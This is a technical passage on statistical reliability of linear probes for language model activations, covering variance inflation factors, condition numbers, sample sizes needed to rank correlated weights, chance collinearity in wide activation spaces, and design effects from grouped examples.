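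The errors in the weights cancel only if the new texts have the same correlations as the training texts. If politeness and formality were unrelated in the new texts, the part of the prediction error that comes from misestimated weights would be 5.3 times as large. A held-out set from the same source as the training texts can't be used to detect this increase.

### Collinearity among many predictors

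A table of pairwise correlations is enough to detect collinearity between two predictors, but it can miss collinearity among many. Suppose a researcher has ten uncorrelated style ratings and adds an overall rating that is nearly their average, with the ten together explaining 98% of its variance. The overall rating correlates with each of the ten at only 0.31, and no other pair correlates at all. Yet the overall rating has a VIF of 50, about the same as for two features with a correlation of 0.99, and each of the original ten has a VIF of 5.9.

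Part-of-speech labels are a more extreme case. With ten equally common categories and one yes-or-no column for each, any two columns correlate at −0.11. But exactly one column is 1 in every row, so the other nine columns determine any given column exactly. If the probe also has a constant term, least squares has no unique solution, and the usual fix is to leave one category out.

Eigenvalues do register such dependence. A small eigenvalue means that some weighted combination of predictors hardly varies, however many predictors it involves. For standardized predictors, the VIF of predictor $j$ is

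$$\mathrm{VIF}_j = \sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{u_{jk}^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $u_{jk}$ is the entry for predictor $j$ in eigenvector $k$. A predictor has a high VIF if it has a substantial entry in an eigenvector with a tiny eigenvalue. That eigenvector also identifies the other predictors involved, which the VIF alone does not. Sharma and colleagues found that such eigenvectors typically alternate in sign across similar predictors, so they resemble the difference in the two-feature case. In their data on superconductors, 81 summaries of chemical composition predict the temperature at which a material loses its electrical resistance. The weighted mean of the atomic radius had a VIF of about 10,000 and also one of the largest weights.

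The *condition number* summarizes the whole set of predictors in one figure:

$$c = \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}}$$

It is the ratio between the standard deviations of the data along the widest and the narrowest direction, and it equals 1 when standardized predictors are all uncorrelated. It also limits every VIF in the set, by a standard result called the Kantorovich inequality:

$$\mathrm{VIF}_j \le \tfrac{1}{4}\left(c + \tfrac{1}{c}\right)^2$$

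Two features with a correlation of 0.9 have a condition number of 4.4 and reach this limit exactly. The eleven style ratings have a condition number of 14.1, and the overall rating reaches the limit. In the superconductor data, the largest eigenvalue is 31.5 and the smallest is about 0.00005, so the condition number is roughly 800.

Researchers don't agree on how high a condition number is too high. *Multicollinearity diagnosis in generalized linear models* (García-García, Bazán Guzmán and Salmerón-Gómez, 2026) reviewed 120 studies that applied ridge-type estimators to real data. Of the 100 that reported a condition number or a similar measure, 61% gave no threshold. Most of the others used 10, 30 or 100, and one paper used 30 for its first dataset and 10 for its second. By the inequality above, thresholds of 10, 30 and 100 would allow VIFs of up to about 26, 225 and 2,500, so a condition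 number below 30 is only weak evidence that the variance of any single weight isn't badly inflated.

Unlike the VIF, the condition number also depends on the units of the predictors. Two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 1 and 10,000 have a condition number of 100, although both have a VIF of 1. Analysts therefore usually rescale the predictors before computing it. García-García and colleagues advise against also centring them, because that hides any near-dependence between a predictor and the constant. This does not matter for ranking weights, because centring affects only the constant, not the other weights or their standard errors.

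### Logistic probes

In a logistic probe, an example counts for more if the probe is unsure about it. If $\hat{p}_i$ is the fitted probability of "yes" for example $i$, the weights have approximately the covariance matrix

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{w}) \approx (X^\top D X)^{-1}, \qquad D_{ii} = \hat{p}_i(1-\hat{p}_i)$$

An example with a fitted probability of 0.5 has weight $D_{ii} = 0.25$, and one with a fitted probability of 0.99 has a weight of about 0.01. The relevant $R^2$ therefore comes from regressing one predictor on the others with each example weighted by $D_{ii}$. It can be very different from the ordinary $R^2$.

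Suppose two standardized, normally distributed features each have a true logistic weight of 3, which makes the probe roughly 90% accurate. If the features are uncorrelated, the probe's predicted probabilities are near 0.5 mainly for texts in which a high value of one feature offsets a low value of the other. The features are negatively related among these texts, so the weighted correlation is −0.75 and each weight has a VIF of 2.3, although the ordinary VIF is 1. If the features instead correlate at 0.9, the weighted correlation is only 0.23 and the VIF falls to 1.06.

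The second probe's weights are less stable than the first's. Each has a variance of about $125/n$, compared with $46/n$ for the first, because correlated features vary much less among the texts to which the probe assigns a probability near 0.5. The VIF leaves out this loss of variation because it only compares a weight's variance with what it would be if the weighted correlations were zero. For logistic probes, the standard error is a better guide to stability than the VIF.

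According to García-García and colleagues, collinearity in the logistic probe matches that in a linear one when the weights are nearly equal, but very unequal weights can create severe collinearity among uncorrelated predictors or hide existing collinearity. Of the studies they reviewed, 36 did not state whether the reported diagnostic used the weighted or the unweighted matrix, and five others used the unweighted one.

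### Measured collinearity in activations

For activations, researchers have published many more eigenvalue spectra than VIFs. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports spectra that follow a power law, in which the $k$-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to $k^{-a}$. The exponent $a$ matters a great deal. If the coordinates are standardized, their average VIF is the average of $1/\lambda_k$. For 4,096 coordinates with a power-law spectrum, this gives:

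| Exponent $a$ | Average VIF |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.4 |
| 1.2 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 66 |
| 2.0 | about 2,200 |

*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) also uses power laws, in this case for the activations inside feedforward blocks. It calculates that when the exponent is above about 1.2, fewer than 10% of the directions account for 80% of the variance.

Collinearity also depends on where in the network the activations come from. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) computed the effective rank of 10 million activations of each type, after removing a few extreme ones. Effective rank measures how evenly the data spread over the available directions. It was about 90% of the number of coordinates for the residual stream and feedforward block outputs, but about 60% for the outputs of attention blocks, which move information between tokens.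 They found the same gap in several families of models.

In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream's standard deviation along every direction was more than 1% of the largest, so its condition number is below 100 and no coordinate can have a VIF above about 2,500. That limit is too loose to show that the weights are stable, but it rules out the near-exact dependence that Sharma and colleagues found in their physics data. For attention outputs, about a quarter of the directions fell below 1%. *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026) found that variance was similarly concentrated in the vectors that attention heads compare with each other in Qwen3-0.6B, where 50 to 60 of the 128 dimensions accounted for 90% of the spectrum.

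An effective rank of 90% seems to contradict *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, which put the effective dimensionality below 100 out of 8,192. The difference may come partly from the measures used. Wang and colleagues' measure uses standard deviations, which give low-variance directions more influence than variances do. If the variances of 4,096 coordinates follow a power law with exponent 1, their measure gives about 3,100 dimensions, while the participation ratio, a common measure based on variances, gives 48. Neither measure can replace a VIF.

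These spectra also come from raw activations, so part of their steepness may reflect unequal variances rather than correlation. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that the effective dimensionality of some models drops sharply in the middle layers, coinciding with unusually large outlier activations. A few coordinates with very large variance can produce such a drop even if the others are only weakly correlated. Standardizing the coordinates and computing the VIFs directly would show how much correlation inflates the variance of each weight in a particular dataset.

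Discarding the low-variance directions, where the weights are least certain, may also discard the feature of interest, because a network may represent it along those directions. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) trained probes to tell which of ten languages a word came from. In the middle layers of every Qwen3 model and most BLOOM models, probes limited to the directions that held 98% of the variance did no better than chance, while probes limited to the directions that held the remaining 2% were at least 99% accurate. The OPT and XGLM models showed no such reversal at any layer.

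### Measured collinearity in dictionary features

Guo and colleagues measured variance inflation directly, for directions that sparse autoencoders had learned in four language models. For each direction, they estimated how far the rest of the activation at the last token predicts the component along it:

| Model | Directions | Median VIF | Share with VIF above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50 | 142 | 98% |
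| Gemma-2-2B | 244 | 78 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 481 | 123 | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 92 | 96% |

A VIF of 100 makes the standard error ten times as large. Guo and colleagues treat their figures as approximate lower bounds, because their method considers only part of the activation space. However, they selected directions with an importance test and used prompts from eleven narrow tasks, many with fixed templates. Activations on varied text could be less collinear.

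The VIFs in the table are for directions in activation space, whereas a probe like that of Feldman and colleagues uses the strengths of dictionary entries as predictors. These may correlate less, since each entry is zero for most tokens. But a dictionary doesn't necessarily separate features that occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained autoencoders on artificial data with five known features, two of which were active at a time on average. When the autoencoder could use only 1.8 entries on average, the entries for four of the features absorbed part of the fifth. The mixing grew with the correlation between the features, and there was none when they were uncorrelated.

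## How many examples make the inflation harmless

Adding texts from the same source doesn't lower the VIF, because the VIF depends on how strongly the features correlate in the population of texts. It does shrink the quantity the VIF multiplies, the error variance divided by the number of texts. With a VIF of 5.3, the politeness weight is as precise with 5,300 texts as it would be with 1,000 if politeness were uncorrelated with formality.

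### Rows for a chosen standard error

Let δ be the largest standard error that a researcher will accept for a weight. Setting the variance formula equal to δ² and solving for the number of rows gives

$$n = \frac{\mathrm{VIF} \times \sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

for a standardized predictor. With an error variance of 1 and a δ of 0.05, this comes to 400 rows for an uncorrelated predictor, about 2,100 for one of two features that correlate at 0.9, and about 20,100 at a correlation of 0.99. Halving δ quadruples each figure. A target that the features predict more closely has a smaller σ² and needs fewer rows.

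Therefore, no single VIF marks the point where collinearity becomes harmful. If the error variance is 1, a VIF of 10 with 100,000 rows gives a standard error of 0.01, and a VIF of 2 with 50 rows gives a standard error of 0.2. Most textbooks would warn only about the first VIF, but the first weight is twenty times as precise. The formula also assumes independent rows, and texts that share a document or a template add less information than independent ones.

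### Rows for ranking two weights

To rank politeness above formality, a researcher needs a precise estimate of the difference between their weights. The VIF is too optimistic here. The variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2/((1-r)n)$, so a true difference $D$ equals two standard errors when

$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{(1-r)D^2}$$

The true weights in the running example are 0.3 and 0.2, so $D$ is 0.1. Separating them by two standard errors takes 800 independent rows if the features are uncorrelated, 8,000 if they correlate at 0.9 and 80,000 if they correlate at 0.99. The tenfold increase at 0.9 is nearly twice the VIF.

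The chance of getting the two weights in the wrong order falls slowly:

| Rows | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.9$ | $r = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 38% | 46% |
| 500 | 6% | 31% | 44% |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 16% | 38% |
| 8,000 | under 0.1% | 2% | 26% |
| 80,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2% |

With 8,000 rows at a correlation of 0.9, the true difference between the weights is about two standard errors. The weights are then in the right order in nearly all samples, but a 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero in only about half of them. Raising that share to 80% takes about 15,700 rows.

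In practice nobody knows $D$ in advance, and a small pilot study estimates it poorly. The first researcher in the running example estimated a difference of 0.40 from 200 texts. The formula then gives 500 rows, but with 500 rows the order comes out wrong 31% of the time. The second researcher, who found −0.30, would plan for about 890. It is safer to set $D$ to the smallest difference that would matter to the conclusion. The pilot's standard error is still useful because it already combines the VIF and the error variance. In these pilots the standard error of the difference is 0.32, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 40 times as many rows, or 8,000.

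Adding texts in which the features are less correlated can greatly reduce the number needed. Each text contributes to the estimate of the difference in proportion to the squared gap between its politeness and its formality, so a text from a collection where the features are uncorrelated contributes, on average, as much as ten from one where they correlate at 0.9. A researcher with 2,000 of the correlated texts could reach the two-standard-error mark by adding either 6,000 more of them or 600 texts in which politeness and formality vary independently. This assumes that both features relate to the activations in the same way in the two collections, which would be doubtful if the new texts were, for example, artificial sentences written for the purpose.

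### Rules of thumb for the VIF

Many textbooks nevertheless give a fixed limit. O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, traces a limit of 10 to several statistics texts and a limit of 5 to another, and also mentions limits of 4 and 30. To show what these leave out, O'Brien compares three hypothetical regressions with three predictors each. The estimated weight is the same in all three. The last column of this table is not O'Brien's. It gives the result if every regression had explained only 40% of the target's variance:

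| | VIF | Variance explained | Rows | Weight ÷ standard error | The same at 40% explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.25 | 40% | 100 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| First comparison | 20 | 90% | 397 | 3.67 | 1.50 |
| Second comparison | 40 | 95% | 1,585 | 7.35 | 2.12 |

A rule based on the VIF would accept the baseline and reject the other two regressions, even though their weights are more precise. O'Brien's arithmetic is correct, but much of that extra precision comes from how well those two regressions fit. A probe that predicts a single coordinate from labelled features may explain far less of the variance. In the running example the two features explain 19% of the variance, so a researcher would have to make up for a high VIF almost entirely with more rows.

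Salmerón-Gómez and García-García (2025), in *rvif*, describe a real model of interest rates with a VIF of 71.5 in which every weight differs significantly from zero. They attribute this mainly to the sample of 131 observations. But 131 divided by 71.5 is only 1.8, so each weight is about as precise as an uncorrelated predictor's weight would be with two observations. The weights can be significant only because the errors are small compared with the effects. For a weight to be significant here, a change of one standard deviation in its predictor must move the predicted interest rate by roughly 1.5 times the typical error. They found the opposite result in a model of American mortgage debt with 17 annual observations and VIFs of 590, 282 and 189. That model explains 92% of the variance, but none of its three weights is significant, and consumer spending gets a negative weight although its correlation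 with mortgage debt is 0.95.

Salmerón-Gómez and García-García propose dividing the VIF by the number of rows times the predictor's variance. For standardized predictors this is VIF/n, which is a better guide than the VIF alone because it includes the sample size. To get a standard error, a researcher must multiply this by the error variance and take the square root.

The econometrician Arthur Goldberger had made the underlying argument through a parody in a 1991 textbook, which Giles (2011) reproduces in full. Goldberger observed that econometrics texts spend many pages on multicollinearity and very few on small samples, and suggested this was because small samples lacked an impressive name. He called the problem "micronumerosity" and wrote the missing chapter. In his parody, "exact micronumerosity" means having no observations at all, while near micronumerosity makes estimates imprecise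 and sensitive to a few new data points. Researchers test for it by counting on their fingers. Some procedures supply a critical sample size below which it becomes a problem, but Goldberger calls these "questionable".

The parody works because collinearity and small samples have the same mathematical effect. The variance of a sample mean is $\sigma^2/n$, and the variance of a weight is $\sigma^2/(n/\mathrm{VIF})$. A VIF of 20 therefore increases the variance as much as losing 95% of the rows. A fixed limit on the VIF is no better justified than a rule that every sample under 200 is invalid, since both ignore how variable the data are and how precise the answer has to be. In the same book, as Econometric Sense (2017) quotes it, Goldberger advises researchers to ask whether the variances of their estimates are too large "for whatever reason". Bet On It's *Goldberger Explains Why My Referee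 Was Wrong* describes a referee who did the opposite, spending over a page objecting to multicollinearity in a regression whose standard errors were small.

Goldberger also mocks the claim that more data can't help if they are "more of the same". O'Brien traces this claim to a 1984 textbook and replies that more rows of the same kind leave the collinearity unchanged but still reduce the variance of the weights, unless the collinearity is perfect.

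Fixed VIF limits can also make an analysis worse. O'Brien warns that researchers often drop a predictor to bring the VIF down, which changes what the remaining weights measure. In the running example, dropping formality would lower the VIF of politeness from 5.3 to 1, but omitted-variable bias would make the politeness weight converge to 0.48 instead of 0.30.

O'Brien goes further and argues that collinearity has done no practical harm if a weight is significant despite it. This is right for a single test of whether the weight is zero, but less reassuring for estimating its size. With 200 texts and a correlation of 0.9, the estimated politeness weight has to exceed about 0.32 to be significant at the 5% level. The true value is 0.30, so every significant positive estimate is too large.

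O'Brien's argument has a more basic limit. Kalnins and Praitis Hill (2024), in *Additional caution regarding rules of thumb for variance inflation factors*, confirm that VIFs far above the usual limits can be harmless, but only if the regression is perfectly specified. Suppose the probe omits a third feature, text length, which has a true weight of 0.1 and correlates at 0.05 with politeness and 0.15 with formality. If politeness and formality were uncorrelated, the omission would hardly matter, and their weights would converge to 0.305 and 0.215. A correlation of 0.9 between them magnifies the error from the omission, just as it magnifies sampling error. Both weights then converge to 0.255, and no number of rows will show that politeness has the larger true weight.

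A low VIF doesn't guarantee that the inflation is harmless either. *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?* (2025) finds no logical basis for the common practice of reporting VIFs below a limit to show that collinearity can't have produced a false positive.

### Ten rows per predictor

Another common rule sets the sample size at ten times the number of predictors. It doesn't account for the VIF, the error variance or the precision the researcher needs. For two predictors, politeness and formality, the rule gives 20 texts. With that many texts and a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference would be 1.0, ten times the true difference. Even with uncorrelated features, it would be 0.32.

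The rule of ten rows per predictor does limit prediction error. When it is met, errors in the weights add only about a tenth of the error variance to the expected squared error, however correlated the predictors are. A probe can therefore meet the rule and predict well while its weights are still mostly noise.

Sharma and colleagues tested this on two physics datasets, using ten and 200 rows per predictor. They describe ten as moderate and realistic in many applications. The first dataset covers 21,263 superconducting materials. Its 81 features are the number of elements in the material and ten statistical summaries of each of eight elemental properties, such as atomic mass and density. The second covers 40,000 particles in a simulated glass-forming liquid. Its 60 features are six measures of a particle's surroundings, such as local density and energy, each averaged over ten distances. The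 target is how far the particle will move.

For each dataset and sample size, Sharma and colleagues drew 500 bootstrap samples, which are random samples of the rows with replacement. They fitted a least-squares regression to each one and recorded the mean and the standard deviation of every weight:

| | Superconductors | Glass |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 81 | 60 |
| Rows at 10 per feature | 810 | 600 |
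| Rows at 200 per feature | 16,200 | 12,000 |
| Variance explained in test data, 200 per feature | 73.5% | 73.9% |

With ten rows per feature, the regressions already predicted well, though they overfit slightly. But the standard deviations of the weights were about as large as their means, and sometimes larger, so a researcher with only one sample could not have relied on the sign of many weights. With 200 rows per feature, the standard deviations were much smaller and the means were almost unchanged.

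The formula implies that even the larger sample is far too small for the worst features. The weighted mean of the atomic radius has a VIF of about 10,000, and the error variance is about 0.26 if the target has a variance of 1, so the standard error is roughly 1.8 with 810 rows and 0.4 with 16,200. Bringing it down to 0.05 would take about a million materials, roughly fifty times as many as the dataset contains.

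The VIFs were even higher in the glass data. The smallest eigenvalue of the features' correlation matrix was about $2 \times 10^{-14}$, which is zero to within floating-point rounding error. At least one combination of the weights is therefore practically undetermined, and its fitted value may depend on how the software handles such a matrix.

In the larger samples, neighbouring features that measure nearly the same thing still often had weights with opposite signs. The mean and the geometric mean of the atomic mass are strongly correlated, and both correlate with the critical temperature in the same direction, but one had a positive weight and the other a negative one. In the glass data, the signs alternated between averages taken over similar distances. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* that this pattern comes from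 the geometry of the features and would persist at any sample size. That is possible, since a negative weight can correctly describe what one feature adds when a nearly identical feature is held constant.

The bootstrap experiment can't fully establish this. Every sample came from the same pool of rows, so at either sample size the mean weights approximate the fit to the whole pool, including any error in that fit. For the atomic radius feature, the standard error with all 21,263 materials is still about 0.35. For the glass data, resampling particles one at a time also wrongly treats them as independent. Nearby particles share most of their surroundings, and the 40,000 particles come from only ten simulated configurations of 4,000 each.

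### Chance collinearity in wide activations

Decoding probes have another source of inflation, which affects them even if no two coordinates correlate in the population. In any finite sample, unrelated coordinates correlate slightly by chance. With 5,000 rows these correlations are typically about 0.014, far too small to notice in a table. But a probe on Llama-2-7B has 4,096 coordinates, and the small correlations add up. When a researcher regresses one coordinate on the 4,095 others, the expected $R^2$ is

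$$\frac{p-1}{n-1} = \frac{4095}{4999} = 0.82$$

and the VIF in the sample is about 5.5. In general, the sample VIF is about $n/(n-p)$ times the population VIF if the coordinates are roughly normally distributed. More data do reduce this part of the inflation, so a VIF computed by software usually falls towards the population value as the sample grows.

The next table applies this to 4,096 uncorrelated, standardized coordinates and an error variance of 1:

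| Rows | Sample VIF | Standard error of a weight | Added squared error on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,200 | 40 | 0.098 | 40 |
| 5,000 | 5.5 | 0.033 | 4.5 |
| 8,000 | 2.0 | 0.016 | 1.0 |
| 50,000 | 1.09 | 0.005 | 0.09 |

Unlike collinearity in the population, chance collinearity also worsens predictions, because new texts don't repeat the accidental correlations of the training texts. Held-out accuracy can therefore reveal it. Emneby and colleagues used about 8,000 prompts for 4,096 coordinates, which may partly explain why their least-squares probe for birth years predicted held-out people worse than a penalized one.

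The standard errors in the table should be judged against the weights, which are also small. If the coordinates contribute equally and together account for as much variance as the error does, each weight is about 0.016 in absolute value, about the same as the standard error with 8,000 rows. Ranking thousands of coordinates also requires a stricter threshold than two standard errors. Even if none of the 4,096 coordinates had any relation to the feature, the largest estimated weight would typically be about 3.8 standard errors from zero.

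Allowing for chance collinearity changes the formula for the required number of rows to

$$n \approx p + \frac{\mathrm{VIF} \times \sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where the VIF is the population value. With two predictors the extra term hardly matters. With 4,096 coordinates, a population VIF of 1 and a δ of 0.005, the total is about 44,000 rows. If the population VIF is 100, close to the medians that Guo and colleagues estimated for sparse-autoencoder directions, it is about 4 million.

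At the other extreme, a probe may have no more training examples than coordinates. Oyeyemi, Bolakale and colleagues, in *Micronumerosity in Classical Linear Regression*, use Goldberger's joke term for this case and note that least squares then can't estimate the regression. More exactly, least squares has infinitely many solutions. With 2,000 texts and 4,096 coordinates, there are at least 2,097 independent ways to change the weights without changing any prediction on the training texts. Software will still return one set of weights, often the one with the smallest sum of squares, and a penalty on large weights also selects one. Either way, the ranking of coordinates by weight depends partly on how that set was selected. Devbunova's first probe for evaluation awareness used 2,152 training texts and a model with 4,096 coordinates, and many other probing datasets are smaller.

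Logistic probes need even more texts. If a weighted sum of the coordinates perfectly separates the "yes" texts from the "no" texts, scaling up its weights always improves the fit of an unpenalized logistic probe, so no finite weights are best. Thomas Cover showed that such a separation usually exists, even for random labels, when there are fewer than about two texts per coordinate. For 4,096 coordinates, this threshold is about 8,200 texts, and it is higher when the activations predict the labels.

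### Rows for accuracy

Much of the advice on sample sizes for probes is about accuracy, which usually takes far fewer examples than ranking correlated weights. In the running example, 200 texts bring the expected squared error to within about 1% of the best possible value at any correlation. Ranking the weights correctly takes 40 times as many texts at a correlation of 0.9 and 400 times as many at 0.99.

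In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) ask how many examples are needed to tell which of two probes is more accurate, for instance when the probes use activations from different networks. They run a small pilot study, take half the difference between the two accuracies as the acceptable error, and solve a bound from learning theory for the number of training examples. For 4,096 coordinates and an acceptable error of 0.05, they get 40,000 independent examples.

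That figure depends on a counting mistake. The bound uses the number of different classifiers that the probe could be. Zhu and colleagues assume that each of the 4,097 parameters takes one of $2^{32}$ values, but they multiply $2^{32}$ by 4,097 instead of raising it to the power of 4,097. With the correct count, the bound requires about 73 million rows, which is far too conservative to be useful.

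Their simulations are a better guide. They looked for sample sizes at which a standard test would detect the difference between two probes at least 80% of the time. With 1,024 training rows and 256 test rows, they could distinguish the language model BERT from a copy they had damaged by training it on scrambled text. They needed about 16,000 training rows and 4,000 test rows to show that a probe can identify the tense of a sentence better from BERT than from GloVe, an older set of word vectors. For the tense comparison, the bound gave sizes from 158,000 to 4.6 million training rows, depending on the accuracy difference in the pilot study. A planned sample size for weights is just as unstable if it relies on the difference found in a small pilot.

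A more recent criterion uses the eigenvalues of the activations. Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, considers the $k$ directions along which the activations are largest on average, and a probe restricted to them. The matrix of average products between coordinates has an eigenvalue for each direction. If the $k$-th eigenvalue is well above the next one, a sample can identify these $k$ directions reliably. Huang proves that this holds once the number of rows exceeds a multiple of

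$$\frac{\log d}{\text{gap}^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and the gap is the difference between the two eigenvalues. To check the condition on real activations, a researcher would split the data in half, compute the matrix for each half and compare half of their difference with the gap. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a probe that fails it may still be stable. Huang tested it only on synthetic data, with 100 to 1,000 rows, and found a sharp change in the error rate at around 500.

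Because the matrix contains no labels, the criterion protects a probe only if the feature lies along the directions with the largest eigenvalues. The language probes for Qwen3 and BLOOM show that a feature may lie elsewhere. The criterion also applies to the set of $k$ directions, not to any single weight. For politeness and formality, the eigenvalues are $1+r$ and $1-r$, so with $k = 1$ the gap is $2r$. As the correlation rises, the gap widens and the criterion becomes easier to meet, even though the two weights become harder to tell apart.

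## Why probe examples are rarely independent draws

The sample sizes so far assume independent rows, but probing datasets usually contain groups of related ones. Recording activations for 50 tokens in each of 200 documents, for example, gives 10,000 rows. These may be equivalent to fewer than 1,000 independent rows for estimating the weight of a document's politeness, and to about 5,000 for a property that changes from word to word.

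### Where the groups come from

Most groups of related examples come from a single document or recording. Tokens from one document share an author, a topic and a style, and a transformer computes each token's activation partly from the tokens around it. Shen and colleagues, for instance, drew up to 15 frames (short slices of sound) from each spoken utterance. A label such as politeness or the speaker's identity applies to the whole text or recording, so extra examples from the same source repeat the same label.

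Words also repeat across documents. If a label depends only on the word, as "names an animal" does, then a thousand occurrences of "dog" amount to one labelled word in a thousand contexts. Even a list of distinct vocabulary entries can contain near-copies. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fitted probes for 35 categories to the vocabulary vectors of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 37% of the positive test examples had a variant of the same word in the training set.

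Templates make the sample size harder to determine. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) built 680 sentences for each demographic attribute it studied, using two versions of each of 340 contexts that differed in one marker, such as "man" or "woman". The contexts combined 84 professions, traits and activities with at most eleven sentence frames. The number of independent examples could be close to any of these figures, depending on how the sentences' errors are correlated.

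The two versions of a context form a matched pair. The second version adds little information about any property they share, but comparing the two directly can give more information about the property that differs than two unrelated rows would.

Some researchers replace templates with paraphrases written by a language model, as the bias study did in a robustness check. But paraphrases of the same sentence still form a group of dependent examples. If one model writes all the paraphrases in a dataset, they also share that model's style. The dataset then samples only one writer, so standard errors computed from it can't include the variation between writers.

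### The design effect of a weight

How much precision a weight loses to grouping depends on two correlations, one for the predictor and one for the errors. The error in $\hat{w}_j$ is $\tilde{x}_j^\top\varepsilon/\tilde{x}_j^\top\tilde{x}_j$, where $\tilde{x}_j$ is the residualized predictor. Suppose that every group has $m$ rows, that all errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and that two errors correlate at $\rho_e$ within a group and at 0 across groups. The numerator then has the variance

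$$\sigma^2\Big(\sum_i \tilde{x}_{ij}^2 + \rho_e \sum_{i \neq k} \tilde{x}_{ij}\tilde{x}_{kj}\Big)$$

where the second sum covers only pairs of rows from the same group. Dividing that sum by its largest possible value gives the *intraclass correlation* of the residualized predictor, a measure of how alike rows from the same group are:

$$\rho_x = \frac{\sum_{i \neq k} \tilde{x}_{ij}\tilde{x}_{kj}}{(m-1)\sum_i \tilde{x}_{ij}^2}$$

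It equals 1 if the residualized predictor is constant within each group, and it is near 0 if values from the same group are unrelated. Substituting it into the variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{w}_j \mid X) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \times \mathrm{VIF}_j \times \big[1 + (m-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_e\big]$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of rows by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent rows that would be equally informative about this weight. For 200 documents of 50 tokens and an error correlation of 0.2:

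| Predictor | $\rho_x$ | Design effect | Effective sample size | The same with a VIF of 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant within each document | 1 | 10.8 | 926 | 176 |
| Varies mostly from token to token | 0.1 | 1.98 | 5,051 | 960 |
| Varies only within documents | −0.02 | 0.8 | 12,500 | 2,375 |

A dataset's effective sample size therefore differs from weight to weight. The value of 0.2 is only an example, and a researcher would have to estimate the error correlation from the residuals.

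For a document-level feature, adding more tokens per document hardly helps. Doubling them from 50 to 100 would raise the effective sample size from 926 to 962, and the limit is 1,000, the number of documents divided by $\rho_e$. Doubling the number of documents instead would raise it to 1,852. Ranking politeness above formality at a correlation of 0.9 took 8,000 independent rows. If both are document-level features, the same precision takes 86,400 rows at 50 tokens per document, or 1,728 documents.

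A small error correlation is enough to matter if the groups are large. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, describe Brent Moulton's study of the earnings of 18,946 workers in 49 US states. Errors within a state correlated at only 0.032. But with an average of 387 workers per state, a predictor measured by state had a design effect of 13.3, so its true standard error was 3.7 times the one calculated without accounting for grouping.

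Unequal group sizes increase the design effect. Cameron and Miller replace $m-1$ with the mean group size minus one, plus the variance of the group sizes divided by their mean. If half of the 200 documents supplied 10 tokens and half supplied 90, the design effect of a document-level feature would rise from 10.8 to 17.2. Grouping by word produces more unequal groups than grouping by document, because a few words make up a large share of any text.

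Grouping can also make an estimate more precise, as in the last row of the table. *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) simulated 40 groups of 10 rows with an error correlation of 0.771. The design effect was 7.94 for a predictor that was constant within groups, as the formula implies. For a predictor that varied only within groups, it was 0.23, or $1-\rho_e$, because comparing rows within a group cancels the error they share.

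Matched pairs work the same way in an encoding probe. With two rows per group and a feature that takes opposite values in them, $\rho_x$ is −1. If the errors in a pair correlate at 0.8, the design effect is 0.2, and 1,000 rows estimate this feature's weight as precisely as 5,000 independent rows would. For a feature that has the same value in both rows, the design effect is 1.8, and the same 1,000 rows are equivalent to 556 independent ones.

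### When the VIF and the design effect multiply

The two factors multiply only if $\rho_x$ is computed from the residualized predictor, because the raw predictor may vary between documents for reasons that other predictors already explain. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) also defines the correlation using the residualized predictor. The simple product also requires groups of equal size and errors with equal variances and equal correlations within groups.

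If politeness and formality are both document-level scores, the residual politeness is also constant within each document. The factors of 5.3 and 10.8 then multiply, so 10,000 rows provide as much information as about 176 independent rows with uncorrelated features.

Suppose a regression includes each sentence's politeness score and the average score of its document, with 50 sentences per document. The document average explains about 80% of the variance in the sentence scores, so the VIF is 5.1. After subtracting the average, the sentence score varies only within documents, so its design effect is 0.8 and the product of the VIF and the design effect is about 4. The raw sentence scores have an intraclass correlation of 0.8, which would suggest a design effect of 8.8 and an incorrect product of 45.

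In a decoding probe with 4,096 coordinates, one coordinate may differ a lot between documents, but the other 4,095 together may almost identify the document. If so, the part of the coordinate that the others don't predict linearly varies mainly within documents. The grouping of examples by document then reduces the precision of the coordinate's weight only slightly, though the coordinate may still have a high variance inflation factor (VIF).

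### Residuals without fresh noise

Textbook regression treats the errors as fresh random noise in each row. A network with fixed parameters normally produces the same activation each time it processes the same text. An encoding probe still leaves large residuals, but they reflect the limits of the regression more than randomness in the network.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, split the residual into two parts:

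$$y - x^\top w = \underbrace{\mu(x) - x^\top w}_{\eta(x),\ \text{misfit}} + \underbrace{y - \mu(x)}_{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the average target among all texts with the predictor values $x$, and $w$ is the best linear fit in the population. The misfit $\eta$ is the part of $\mu(x)$ that the linear fit misses. In an encoding probe, $\varepsilon$ contains everything that distinguishes texts with identical labels, such as length and topic. $\varepsilon$ looks random only because the researcher drew the texts at random.

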